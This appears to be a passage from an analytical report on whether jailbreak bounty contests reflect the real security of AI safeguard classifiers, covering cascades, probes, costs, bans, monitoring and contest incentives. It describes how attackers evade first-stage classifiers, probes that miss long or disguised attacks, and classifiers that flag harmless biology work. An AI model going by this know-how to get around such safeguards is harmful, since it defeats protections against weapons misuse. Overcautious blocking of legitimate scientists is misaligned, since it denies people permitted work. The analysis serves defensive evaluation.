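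A cascade can also miss attacks that its second stage would have caught, because an attacker only has to evade the first stage. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. A contest in which the second stage checks everything would therefore overstate the security of a product that uses the cascade.

A developer also can't estimate a product's running cost from a contest. Most contest requests are suspicious, so the first stage escalates far more of them than it would in a product. If it escalated all of them, the average cost would be 1.33 instead of 0.43, about three times as much.

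### Linear probes

The much cheaper first stage was a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

probe score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*,

where the *a*'s are the activations and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A high score means that the exchange looks harmful. The guarded model has to compute the activations anyway to write its answer, so the only extra cost is the multiplying and adding.

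Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads all of them needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is harder than running it. The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token as it arrives, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give high scores to harmless openings that happened to come before harmful content. The team therefore weighted the error at each token in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the probe's smoothed score there. This penalizes confident false alarms heavily but gives almost no weight to low-scoring tokens, so the probe can keep its score low until the harmful part begins.

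The team tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges from past attacks, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe let through fewer attacks than the first cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as few as the second-stage classifier, which the team had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the small classifier with the Haiku classifier, probably because the probe's errors overlapped less with those of the two classifiers.

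The recorded attacks came from people who weren't trying to fool a probe, so they provide weaker evidence than a contest would. The team also cut the conversations to 20,000 tokens, so the test leaves out very long inputs, which are known to be difficult for probes. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer has to train and test a new one for each new model.

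### From 150 to 3.5

The 2026 paper compares the computing cost of all four of its systems, with the previous generation of safeguards set at 100.

| System | Relative cost | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation, two classifiers | 100 | Baseline |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | A larger model reads the answers |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | Cheaper first stage, newer models and more efficient software |
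| Production-grade | 3.5 | A probe replaces the first-stage classifier |

The cascade formula connects the last two rows. If the two-stage cascade's cost of 27.8 is 0.433 of the cost of running its second stage on everything, then running that stage on everything would cost about 64. At the shadow deployment's 5.5% escalation rate, and if the probe is free, the production-grade system would cost 5.5% of 64, or 3.5, which matches the reported figure.

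One published figure doesn't fit as well. Cunningham and colleagues say that updating the second stage cut its compute to a third of the original exchange classifier's, which would put it at 50 instead of 64. The final system's compute would then be about 2.8. Rounding may explain some of the difference, and the saving is very large with either figure.

Because the first stage costs almost nothing to run, the total cost depends almost entirely on the escalation rate. If the probe escalated 11% of traffic instead of 5.5%, the cost would double. In the earlier cascade, doubling escalation from 10% to 20% would raise the cost by only 23%. The probe flags harmless science more often than separate classifiers do, so a product used mainly by scientists could cost noticeably more to protect.

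The team's offline tests suggested an even larger saving, with a probe cascade that was more robust than the Haiku classifier and used a hundredth of the compute. At the 5.5% escalation rate seen on live traffic, the cascade uses about 18 times less compute than running that classifier on everything. The live saving may be smaller because Anthropic chose a more cautious threshold, or because the probe flagged more ordinary traffic than expected.

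### What the 3.5% is a percentage of

The new safeguards use 3.5% as much compute as the previous safeguards. The paper labels these percentages "relative compute overhead", so a reader could easily conclude that the new safeguards add 3.5% to the compute needed to run Claude.

Anthropic says the classifiers add roughly 1% to the model's compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is plausible because, if the previous safeguards added about 23.7%, as the 2025 version did, classifiers that use 3.5% as much compute would add about 0.8%.

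This figure also depends on which model the classifiers guard. The production-grade system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Opus 4. If prices roughly follow computing costs, the same classifiers would add about 5% to the cost of running Sonnet 4.5. A developer can therefore make the overhead look smaller by reporting it as a percentage of the cost of its most expensive model.

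In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that classifiers make up close to 5% of total inference costs for some of the company's models. This is similar to the estimate for Sonnet 4.5, but he doesn't name the models or the version of the classifiers, so the match may be a coincidence.

Amodei also worries that competition could push companies to remove their classifiers to save money, since nothing requires companies to keep them. The newer designs weaken this incentive because they add 1% to costs rather than 24%, so removing them would give a company little price advantage. But a company could also save money less visibly by switching to a smaller classifier or raising the threshold for escalation, and an earlier contest result would not cover the cheaper system.

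### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade for biology. Cunningham and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, describe a fast classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology. Biology-related content then goes to a second classifier that takes more compute to run. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of a jailbreak attempt.

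With a topic filter, the escalation rate depends on how much traffic concerns biology. Suppose the first tier costs 1% as much as the guarded model and the second costs as much as the model. If 2% of traffic concerns biology, the overhead is 1% + 2% × 100% = 3%. In a product for life scientists where 80% of traffic concerns biology, it rises to 81%. The developer of such a product would have a strong reason to use a cheaper second tier, which a contest on the general product wouldn't test.

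A topic filter has a simpler task than a jailbreak detector, and it sends even innocent-looking biology questions to the better classifier. But an attacker who disguises a biology question as something else may avoid that classifier.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes another compute-heavy component, Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reasons about whether content breaks a written policy. OpenAI can change the policy without retraining the model. It often launches new products with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute.

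Participants in a contest held soon after a launch may therefore attack a stricter and more expensive configuration than the one customers use a few months later. A reader would need to know how the policies and the computing budget had changed to apply the contest's result to the later product.

The 16% is a share of the total, whereas the 23.7% for Anthropic's 2025 system is an addition to the model's own cost. To convert between them,

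share of total = overhead / (1 + overhead).

| Safeguards | Added to the model's cost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chemical-weapons version, 2025 | 23.7% | 19% |
| Anthropic's 2026 system, on Opus 4.0 traffic | About 1% | About 1% |
| Classifiers on some Claude models, January 2026 | About 5% | Close to 5% |
| Safety reasoning in some OpenAI launches | Up to 19% | Up to 16% |

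On the same basis, OpenAI's highest figure is close to Anthropic's 2025 figure. But the figures cover different work, because OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner for image and video generation, while Anthropic's 2025 classifiers covered only chemical weapons.

OpenAI has released related models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, for other developers to use. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that these models can take a lot of time and computing, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. TechInformed reports that OpenAI recommends using lightweight filters and calling the reasoning model selectively, which is again a cascade.

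The technical report also compares classifier versions with about 20 billion and about 120 billion parameters, and the larger one did no better on two public benchmarks. The comparison uses F1, a score that combines the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Both versions scored 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, and on ToxicChat the smaller one scored 79.9% and the larger one 79.3%. These benchmarks use fixed examples, so they don't show whether the larger version would be harder for a persistent attacker to fool.

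### Google's probes and very long inputs

Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes are in production on Gemini. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every request with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. Their probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models used for comparison. The probes in the paper read only users' inputs, so the results don't show how well the method would stop an answer that becomes harmful partway through.

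Their cascade uses the probe differently from Anthropic's. It lets a request through if the probe score is low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to Flash, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Sending uncertain cases to the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than sending them to Flash.

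The team trained most of the probes on short prompts. For the long-input tests, it inserted harmful requests into collections of code, producing inputs that averaged about 900,000 tokens. The table shows how often each classifier missed attacks or flagged harmless requests.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
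| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

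The simplest probe missed almost every long attack because it averages its scores over the whole input. A harmful request of 50 tokens has almost no effect on an average over 900,000. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the harmless text still outweighed the request.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the input solves this problem but flags more long harmless inputs, because they have many more chances to produce one high score. The linear probe with a moving average caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

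Google's selected probe calculates a weighted average over each ten-token window and uses the highest one. This reduced both false positives and false negatives on long inputs without training on long examples. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations didn't fit in the training chips' memory.

A contest made up of short chat prompts wouldn't have revealed the failure on long inputs, which the product accepts. Conversely, a probe that does well on long documents may still be weak against the persistent, inventive attacks that contestants use.

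The selected probe's results show this weakness. The probe costs much less to run than Flash, and its overall error seems only slightly higher, at 2.64% compared with 2.04%. But that measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash and twice as many attacks that another model had disguised, although it caught more of the known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

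## Account for bans, rate limits and monitoring

A contestant can trigger a classifier thousands of times and keep trying. If a customer did the same, the developer could send a warning, slow the account down, investigate it or ban it. Contestants can therefore get many more attempts than customers, which can make a product look weaker in a contest than it is. The size of this effect depends on how quickly the developer acts and how easily a banned person can return, and developers publish little about either.

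### What contestants have permission to do

Before testing a system, security researchers usually look for a safe harbour, a company's promise not to punish good-faith testing. Contestants need this promise to cover both lawsuits and account bans, since an automated system may ban someone the company would never sue.

The public descriptions of these programmes contain little about either promise. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) covers the application, the non-disclosure agreement and the reward, but has no clause protecting participants' accounts. For its February 2025 demo, Anthropic asked entrants to follow its Responsible Disclosure Policy and referred them to HackerOne for the prize conditions. Cunningham and colleagues mention explicit terms on storing and using participants' data in the later 2026 campaigns, but no exemption from bans. Any exemption may be in the agreements participants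 accept when they join.

Anthropic evidently let contestants continue after a block. In the 2024 bounty, each of the 183 active participants was blocked at least three times. For the last two campaigns of the 2026 paper, Anthropic gave participants a separate model alias that used no credits, so failed attempts cost them nothing. The alias would also have let Anthropic apply different account rules to bounty traffic, although Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether it did.

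In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round, the rule against triggering moderation covered only the winning prompt, so a contestant could presumably trigger moderation many times while searching for it. Applicants needed an existing ChatGPT account. If they used those accounts for their attacks and had no clear exemption from bans, some may have held back for fear of losing them. The contest's results would then understate what a less cautious attacker could do.

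### From flags to lost accounts

The 2026 paper doesn't give the number of flags, but its count of attack queries includes only users with more than 5% of their queries refused, which sets a minimum. For the production-grade system's 198,000 queries, this means

flags > 0.05 × 198,000 = 9,900.

If a product had banned each account after ten flags, the contestants would have lost about 990 accounts in total. Across all four campaigns in the paper, the same calculation gives at least 84,400 flags and about 8,440 lost accounts.

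One attacker wouldn't have to replace all 990. The contestant who found the only high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade system took 30 hours, or about 3,420 queries at the campaign's average of 114 an hour. The table shows how many accounts the contestant would have lost at different flag rates.

| Share of queries flagged | Queries before each ban | Flags in 3,420 queries | Accounts lost |
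|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 34 | 3 |
| 5% | 200 | 171 | 17 |
| 20% | 50 | 684 | 68 |
| 50% | 20 | 1,710 | 171 |

Losing 17 accounts would be a nuisance for a determined attacker, but losing 171 might end the attempt. A developer that recognised a returning attacker could end it much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues don't publish flag rates for individual participants, so we don't know how many accounts an attacker would actually lose in this search.

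### The same rule applied to customers

If the classifier flags 0.05% of a customer's queries, the average rate for Anthropic's 2026 system, a customer who sends 50 harmless queries a week would trigger the ten-flag rule after about 20,000 queries, or nearly eight years. A biologist who sends the same number of harmless queries but has 5% of them flagged would trigger it after about 200 queries, or four weeks.

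Her flag rate is also at the 2026 paper's cut-off for attackers. That cut-off makes sense in a bounty, where most participants are there to attack, but in a product it would group some biologists with attackers.

The biologist's ten flags are not much stronger evidence than one, because they have a common cause, her subject. If the classifier wrongly flags one of her questions about toxins as an attack, it will probably wrongly flag the next. Ten flags would be much stronger evidence if the classifier's mistakes were independent, because an ordinary customer would then almost never collect ten by chance.

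Attackers are also rare. Suppose a product has 100,000 customers who each send 200 queries a month. They include 1,000 biologists and 20 attackers, and the classifier flags 5% of the biologists' queries and 20% of the attackers' queries. If the developer bans everyone who reaches ten flags in a month, it will ban essentially all the attackers, about 540 biologists and almost nobody else. About 96% of the banned accounts will belong to biologists.

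A shorter counting period makes wrongful bans less likely. If the count restarts each week, the biologist who sends 50 queries a week has less than a 1% chance of a ban over a year, assuming each query has the same independent chance of a flag. A contestant working at the average pace, with the same 5% flag rate, would still reach ten flags in under two hours. But the developer would miss any attacker whose flags came no faster than the biologist's, and might still ban a biologist whose AI agent sent requests much faster.

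Some of the biologist's flags may be correct under the developer's rules or fall within its safety margin. She loses one answer when a flag leads to a block, or only some quality if a weaker model takes over, but a ban removes her access to the whole product. A developer that uses a wide safety margin therefore needs better evidence for a ban than for a block.

### Published ban counts

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The table compares this with figures from the January 2026 edition and from Anthropic's report on late 2024. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

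| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned about 42,000 bans, equal to about 0.4% of the number it issued. That percentage doesn't measure how many bans were wrong, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones were overturned, about 1.2 million people would have been wrongly banned. The true number is probably much lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It could still be well above 42,000, because some wrongly banned people don't appeal and Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals.

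About the same proportion of banned users appealed in each of the three periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026. Either Anthropic's bans became less accurate or its reviewers became more willing to reverse them.

These figures don't measure how Anthropic treats people whom its weapons classifiers flag. The company doesn't break the bans down by reason, and they include bans for breaching its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Even with 11.4 million bans, very few may be for biology. To judge whether the bans reach weapons-related attackers or honest scientists, an outsider would need to know how many began with a biology or chemistry flag and how appeals against those bans were decided.

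### What OpenAI does after repeated flags

OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, according to its guide for organisations that build products on its models. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5.

OpenAI can act against one user instead of the whole organisation if the organisation sends a safety identifier, a fixed code for each of its users. It may first hold back that user's answers while it runs further checks. For a high-confidence violation, it blocks the identifier from its models completely. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to correct.

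These identifiers are optional, but without them one member's behaviour can affect everyone in an organisation. In its rules on suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI warns that it may temporarily revoke an entire organisation's access if the organisation doesn't provide an identifier for each user. If 40 biologists in a laboratory without identifiers each sent 50 queries a week and the classifier flagged 5%, the laboratory would collect 100 flags a week. Under the invented ten-flag rule, it would lose access on the first day.

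OpenAI has also slowed accounts without banning them. In June 2026, OpenAI said in its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a high volume of risky requests in those two fields could lead to temporary checks on everything an account sent to two of its GPT-5.6 models, including requests on other subjects. Activity in its coding tool Codex could affect the same person's requests in ChatGPT. The July version of the page omits this passage. It explains that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the rules, and it tells people to contact support if OpenAI repeatedly blocks clearly harmless requests.

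Some scientists have found the checks disruptive. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user doing diabetes research complains that the model Astra pauses for extra thought at every turn and occasionally censors harmless requests. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but account-level checks would produce a delay on every turn.

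According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company rerouted some requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to a fallback, and affected accounts could regain access by joining its trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. That would be fairer to customers whom the classifier flags by mistake, but it would also give attackers more chances to try again, as in a contest.

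#### Delays and caps

OpenAI's guide doesn't give the number of flagged requests that triggers each step. Neither the guide nor Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report gives an hourly or daily cap on flagged requests, so outsiders can't calculate how long the contestants' attacks would have taken on a real account.

The effect of a rate limit would depend heavily on its type. Adding ten seconds to every request would add 9.5 hours to the 3,420 queries in the earlier example, while a cap of 100 queries a day would spread them over more than a month. Most paying customers would not accept a cap that low, but a developer could apply it only to accounts with several recent flags. The biologist in the earlier example, who sends 50 queries a week, would hardly notice the cap, so a cap can disrupt honest users much less than a ban.

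### What Anthropic monitors and how long it keeps data

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Classifiers block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful offline monitors check traffic afterwards for jailbreaks the classifiers missed. These monitors can use more time and computation, but they can't stop an answer the user has already received. The report doesn't specify how many flags lead to a ban.

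Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that the company planned to run these monitors on bug bounty traffic as well, to see how reliably they identify people who get past the real-time classifiers. The report doesn't include results, which would be excellent evidence for comparing a contest with a product. If the monitors flagged 90% of successful contestants within a day, for example, a similar attacker on the product would usually have little time to use a jailbreak before Anthropic could act.

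Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators examine suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the defences. Anthropic (2026) published a set of such cases in September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, they date from December 2025 to August 2026 and include biological research. These reports show that Anthropic catches some misuse, but not what share, because they contain only cases it found.

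#### Thirty days of data

For its most capable models, Anthropic normally keeps customers' prompts and the models' answers for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically unless they are needed for a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, which include all versions of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The retention rule also applies on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

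A 30-day record may cover only part of the activity behind the threat that worries Anthropic most. The company's 2025 safeguards report assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If someone sent 60 relevant queries evenly over 90 days, a 30-day record would contain about 20 of them. An early flag could still lead Anthropic to investigate and keep the rest.

Many businesses objected to any retention. Before the Mythos-class models, eligible customers could have zero data retention, under which Anthropic analysed their prompts and answers but didn't store them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic relaxed its 30-day retention rule less than three months after introducing it. For a limited time, eligible customers can now use zero data retention with Fable models for their own internal applications.

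Anthropic is preparing a longer-term replacement, introduced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, alerts will go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic will read them. If an employee tries to misuse the model, the first person to investigate may therefore work for the same company. OpenAI has announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to monitor traffic without keeping customers' prompts or answers.

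Classifiers and automated enforcement still apply to customers with zero retention, so an attacker among them would still face blocks and possibly a ban. But Anthropic cannot review these customers' old conversations when it discovers a new jailbreak. Participants in its later 2026 bounties had to document how they developed their attacks, so Anthropic may know much more about a contestant's attack than about the same attack by a customer.

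### Whether contest results are too pessimistic

In its results from the February 2025 demo, Anthropic argued that a real attacker would have a harder time than the entrants, because the company could monitor a real product for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate those users, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. On this view, a successful jailbreak in a contest overstates the danger to the product.

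The argument for taking bans into account is strongest for people who have to find a jailbreak themselves. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, the four people who cleared the demo each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. Someone who attacked a product for that long would probably trigger many flags, and a quick ban could stop them before they succeeded.

All four cleared the final question on the sixth or seventh day of the demo. If a developer waited seven days after the first warning to cut off access, as OpenAI usually does under its GPT-5 process, all four could have finished before losing their accounts. But OpenAI can block an individual sooner when it is confident of a violation.

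Bans also do much less against someone who already has a working jailbreak. If that person sends 50 queries and the classifier flags 5% of them, they trigger 2.5 flags on average, far below the ten in the invented rule. Anthropic considers publicly known universal jailbreaks the most important threat, and with those, somebody else has already done the searching and triggered the flags. A contest result may then be a fair guide to the product, because the threat depends on whether a jailbreak exists and keeps working.

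#### New and stolen accounts

A ban stops a person only if they can't easily get another account. In its guide, OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, and warns that individual blocks won't be effective otherwise. Anthropic considers the theft of a trusted customer's access key a possible route to a model with fewer safeguards. It pays outside companies to watch for leaked keys and thinks this route is unlikely to succeed. Neither company's document gives the number of banned people who return, so Anthropic's 11.4 million bans could include many accounts belonging to the same people.

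#### Traffic that the developer doesn't keep

The evidence that monitoring is weaker here comes from Anthropic, which introduced the 30-day rule to look for patterns of misuse and then made exceptions to it. But there is no public evidence that attackers have worked through customers with zero retention. Anthropic has to approve these businesses for the arrangement and can withdraw it after misuse, so an ordinary attacker may find it hard to get this kind of access.

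#### Cloud platforms and other intermediaries

Customers can also use Claude through a cloud provider. According to Anthropic's 2025 activation report, the real-time classifiers are the same in every environment, but offline monitoring has "some technical implementation differences". Anthropic doesn't explain these differences publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether they make misuse harder to detect.

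The evidence is better for companies that pass on other people's requests without permission. CNN reports that Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, of secretly diverting their users' requests to Claude. Anthropic may then see only the intermediary's accounts, not the person who wrote a request. The accusations concern Anthropic's competitors, so they aren't evidence that people seeking weapons use this route or that authorised cloud providers have the same problem.

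#### Slow review

Delay is the best-documented weakness. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, and that some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but the users who got guides already had them by then. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* adds that experts who reviewed the conversations found some responses lethally accurate. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's safety measures had become significantly stronger.

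Neither account gives the time between the first dangerous answer and the suspension. A suspension after one day could come too late if the user needed only a few answers, but one after a week might still disrupt a project that required months of help.

The volume of flags makes quick human review difficult. A product with 100 million queries a day and a 0.05% flag rate would produce 50,000 flags a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 4,200 hours, or a day's work for more than 500 people. A developer would have to let software close most cases or have people read only the most worrying ones. Automation is faster but more likely to ban users because of the classifier's mistakes.

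#### Attacks that draw few flags

A rule based on flags would hardly affect an attacker who rarely sets off the classifier. OpenAI requires a winning prompt to avoid moderation, which suggests that it considers such attacks possible, but it hasn't published whether anyone has found one. Offline monitors might detect an attack that the real-time classifier misses, but there are no public figures for how often they do.

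The 2026 paper can't settle this either. Its 5% cut-off removes people with few refusals from the count of attack queries, so the most skilled contestants could be missing from the published effort figures. For each successful attack, Cunningham and colleagues would need to report how many flags the contestant drew before finding it and how many the finished attack drew across the eight questions. The first number would show how much a ban rule could have slowed the search, and the second would show whether the rule would have stopped anyone who used the finished attack.

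## Allow for the help contestants get and for classifiers that stay fixed

Contestants also get help that someone attacking a product would not. In its results from the February 2025 demo, Anthropic said two main differences from real threats made jailbreaks easier to find. An automatic grader told entrants when an answer was good enough, and the classifiers stayed the same for the whole week. But real attackers have advantages too, such as unlimited time and no obligation to reveal what they find.

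### What contestants are told and given

The table compares the help and rewards in Anthropic's contests.

| | 2024 bounty | February 2025 demo | Last two campaigns in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on answers | One retry, for most of the programme | Automatic grader, which entrants could rerun | Not stated |
| Design of the safeguards | Described to contestants | Public, with some details left out | Not stated, but earlier designs were public |
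| Sample questions with rubrics | None mentioned | None mentioned | Four retired questions |
| Largest prize | $15,000 per report | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 | Not published |

An entrant whose answer failed the demo's grader could change the prompt and try again. The 2024 bounty gave much less feedback. Contestants learned which of their answers had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, but never saw their scores, and could resubmit only once. Sharma and colleagues considered even this more feedback than a typical user would get. The demo's extra feedback may be one reason it produced a universal jailbreak and the bounty didn't, although chance could also explain the difference.

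Repeated grading can also turn a poor answer into a pass. Suppose a grader wrongly passes an inadequate answer 5% of the time and each run is independent. If an entrant submits the same answer 20 times, the chance of at least one wrong pass is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Entrants in the demo had a legitimate reason to rerun the grader, because it refused to grade about 10% of submissions on one question. Anthropic regraded the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth, in case the grader had failed them by mistake. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how often the grader passed people by mistake. It examined the four full successes itself, so mistaken passes are a bigger concern for the 339 people who passed at least one question.

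The other kinds of help probably matter less. A real attacker can read Anthropic's papers too, so a description of the safeguards gives contestants only a small advantage. Free access also saves them little money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a query with 2,000 tokens in and 1,000 out costs about two cents. The 3,420 queries estimated earlier for the one high-risk vulnerability would cost about $72.

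Cunningham and colleagues found that sample questions and rubrics improved the quality of submissions. Some of that improvement may have come from contestants learning what the grader rewards, which would not help an attacker outside the contest. The samples also saved Anthropic time because contestants submitted fewer irrelevant reports.

### Why a novice could not check answers so cheaply

Someone who wanted to use the information would have no rubric. According to Anthropic, they could test an answer only by following its instructions, which is much harder and slower than running a grader.

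A calculation shows how much this could matter. Sharma and colleagues made a simple model of a scientific process with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step and otherwise gets partial information. They took the 60% from their most successful contestant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If the process has ten steps and each needs a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is

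0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%.

Suppose the attacker can ask again, and each try has the same 60% chance. With a grader, the attacker repeats each question until the answer passes and needs about 17 tries for all ten. Without one, a novice who can't tell a complete answer from an incomplete one doesn't know which questions to repeat. If the novice had to test each answer by trying it out, at a week per test, the 17 tries would take about four months.

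The model probably overestimates the difficulty because it treats the steps as independent, when a jailbreak that works for one step is likely to work for similar ones. A novice could also compare several answers to the same question, which would reveal random errors but not a mistake the AI makes every time. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative rather than a precise estimate.

Jailbreaks can also make the model less accurate, and a novice would have trouble noticing. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with and without two attacks that disguise requests and answers. Accuracy was 74.2% without an attack, 32.3% with the first attack and 49% with the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second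 removed about half.

A trained scientist might catch such errors without a grader. A contest with a grader is therefore a poor imitation of a novice's attack, and is closer to an attack by someone who already knows the field. Anthropic's argument about the grader is sound for its classifiers' main purpose, which is to stop novices from getting expert-level help.

### What real attackers have that contestants lack

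All four people who cleared the demo did so on its last two days. If Anthropic had planned a five-day event, it would have reported that nobody cleared it. A real attacker can keep working for months and can return when a new model comes out.

Contestants also have to show the developer what they found, and the developer can then fix it. An attacker can keep a working jailbreak secret and use it until someone notices. The developer's monitoring may detect it, but no outside researcher will report it.

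A real attacker isn't limited to the contest's questions either. Contestants in the 2026 campaigns needed one strategy for eight questions, some of which might be much harder than others to get answered. A real attacker can skip any question they already know the answer to and use a different method for each of the rest. But they can't skip a hard question if the answer is essential, whereas a contestant can give up on it and still collect a smaller payment.

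The contestants may also differ from real attackers in skill. Anthropic chose the 405 people it invited in 2024 for their available time, experience of attacking AI models and ethical judgement. They included professors, professional testers and motivated newcomers. Screening for ethics excludes the people the safeguards are meant to stop, though it is sensible when contestants will be handling dangerous material. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the group represented only some potential adversaries. They also tested only a chatbot with preset questions, so the results provide little evidence about a model that works as an agent with tools.

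More skilled people can also find jailbreaks that contestants miss. For example, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

### What the prizes encourage

The February 2025 demo began without a prize. On its third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. A two-person team won the larger prize, another entrant won the smaller one, and Anthropic gave the other two successful entrants $25,000 between them. The first full successes came at least three days after the offer, so the extra time, the prize money or both could have led to them.

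The demo's count of one universal jailbreak is a minimum, because the prize was only for the first and other entrants may have stopped looking when they heard that someone had won.

Average pay was low. About $92,000 of the 2024 payments went to jailbreak reports, and the rest went to people who answered a survey about their hours. The payments for reports averaged about $19 an hour over an estimated 4,720 hours. The demo paid about $15 an hour over an estimated 3,700 hours. A few people earned much more and most earned nothing, so a skilled specialist with other work available might not have entered.

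A well-funded attacker could buy much more effort. In the 2026 paper, contestants spent about 1,736 hours on the production-grade system without finding a universal jailbreak. If they had won the $35,000 top prize at the end of that time, it would have come to about $20 an hour. An organisation that hired specialists at an assumed $200 an hour would pay about $347,000 for the same time, about ten times the top prize.

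The payment rules also affect how far contestants take an attack. The 2024 bounty paid nothing extra for detail beyond the halfway mark, so its count of fully detailed answers may understate what contestants could have obtained.

In the last two campaigns, Anthropic multiplied the payment by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give. One such answer would add $1,750 to a $35,000 payment. If the multipliers compound and no maximum applies, eight such answers would add about 48%. This gave contestants some reason to continue past 50% but none to go beyond 75%, whereas an attacker who needed complete instructions would have to keep going.

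### Quick repair and the Fable 5 suspension

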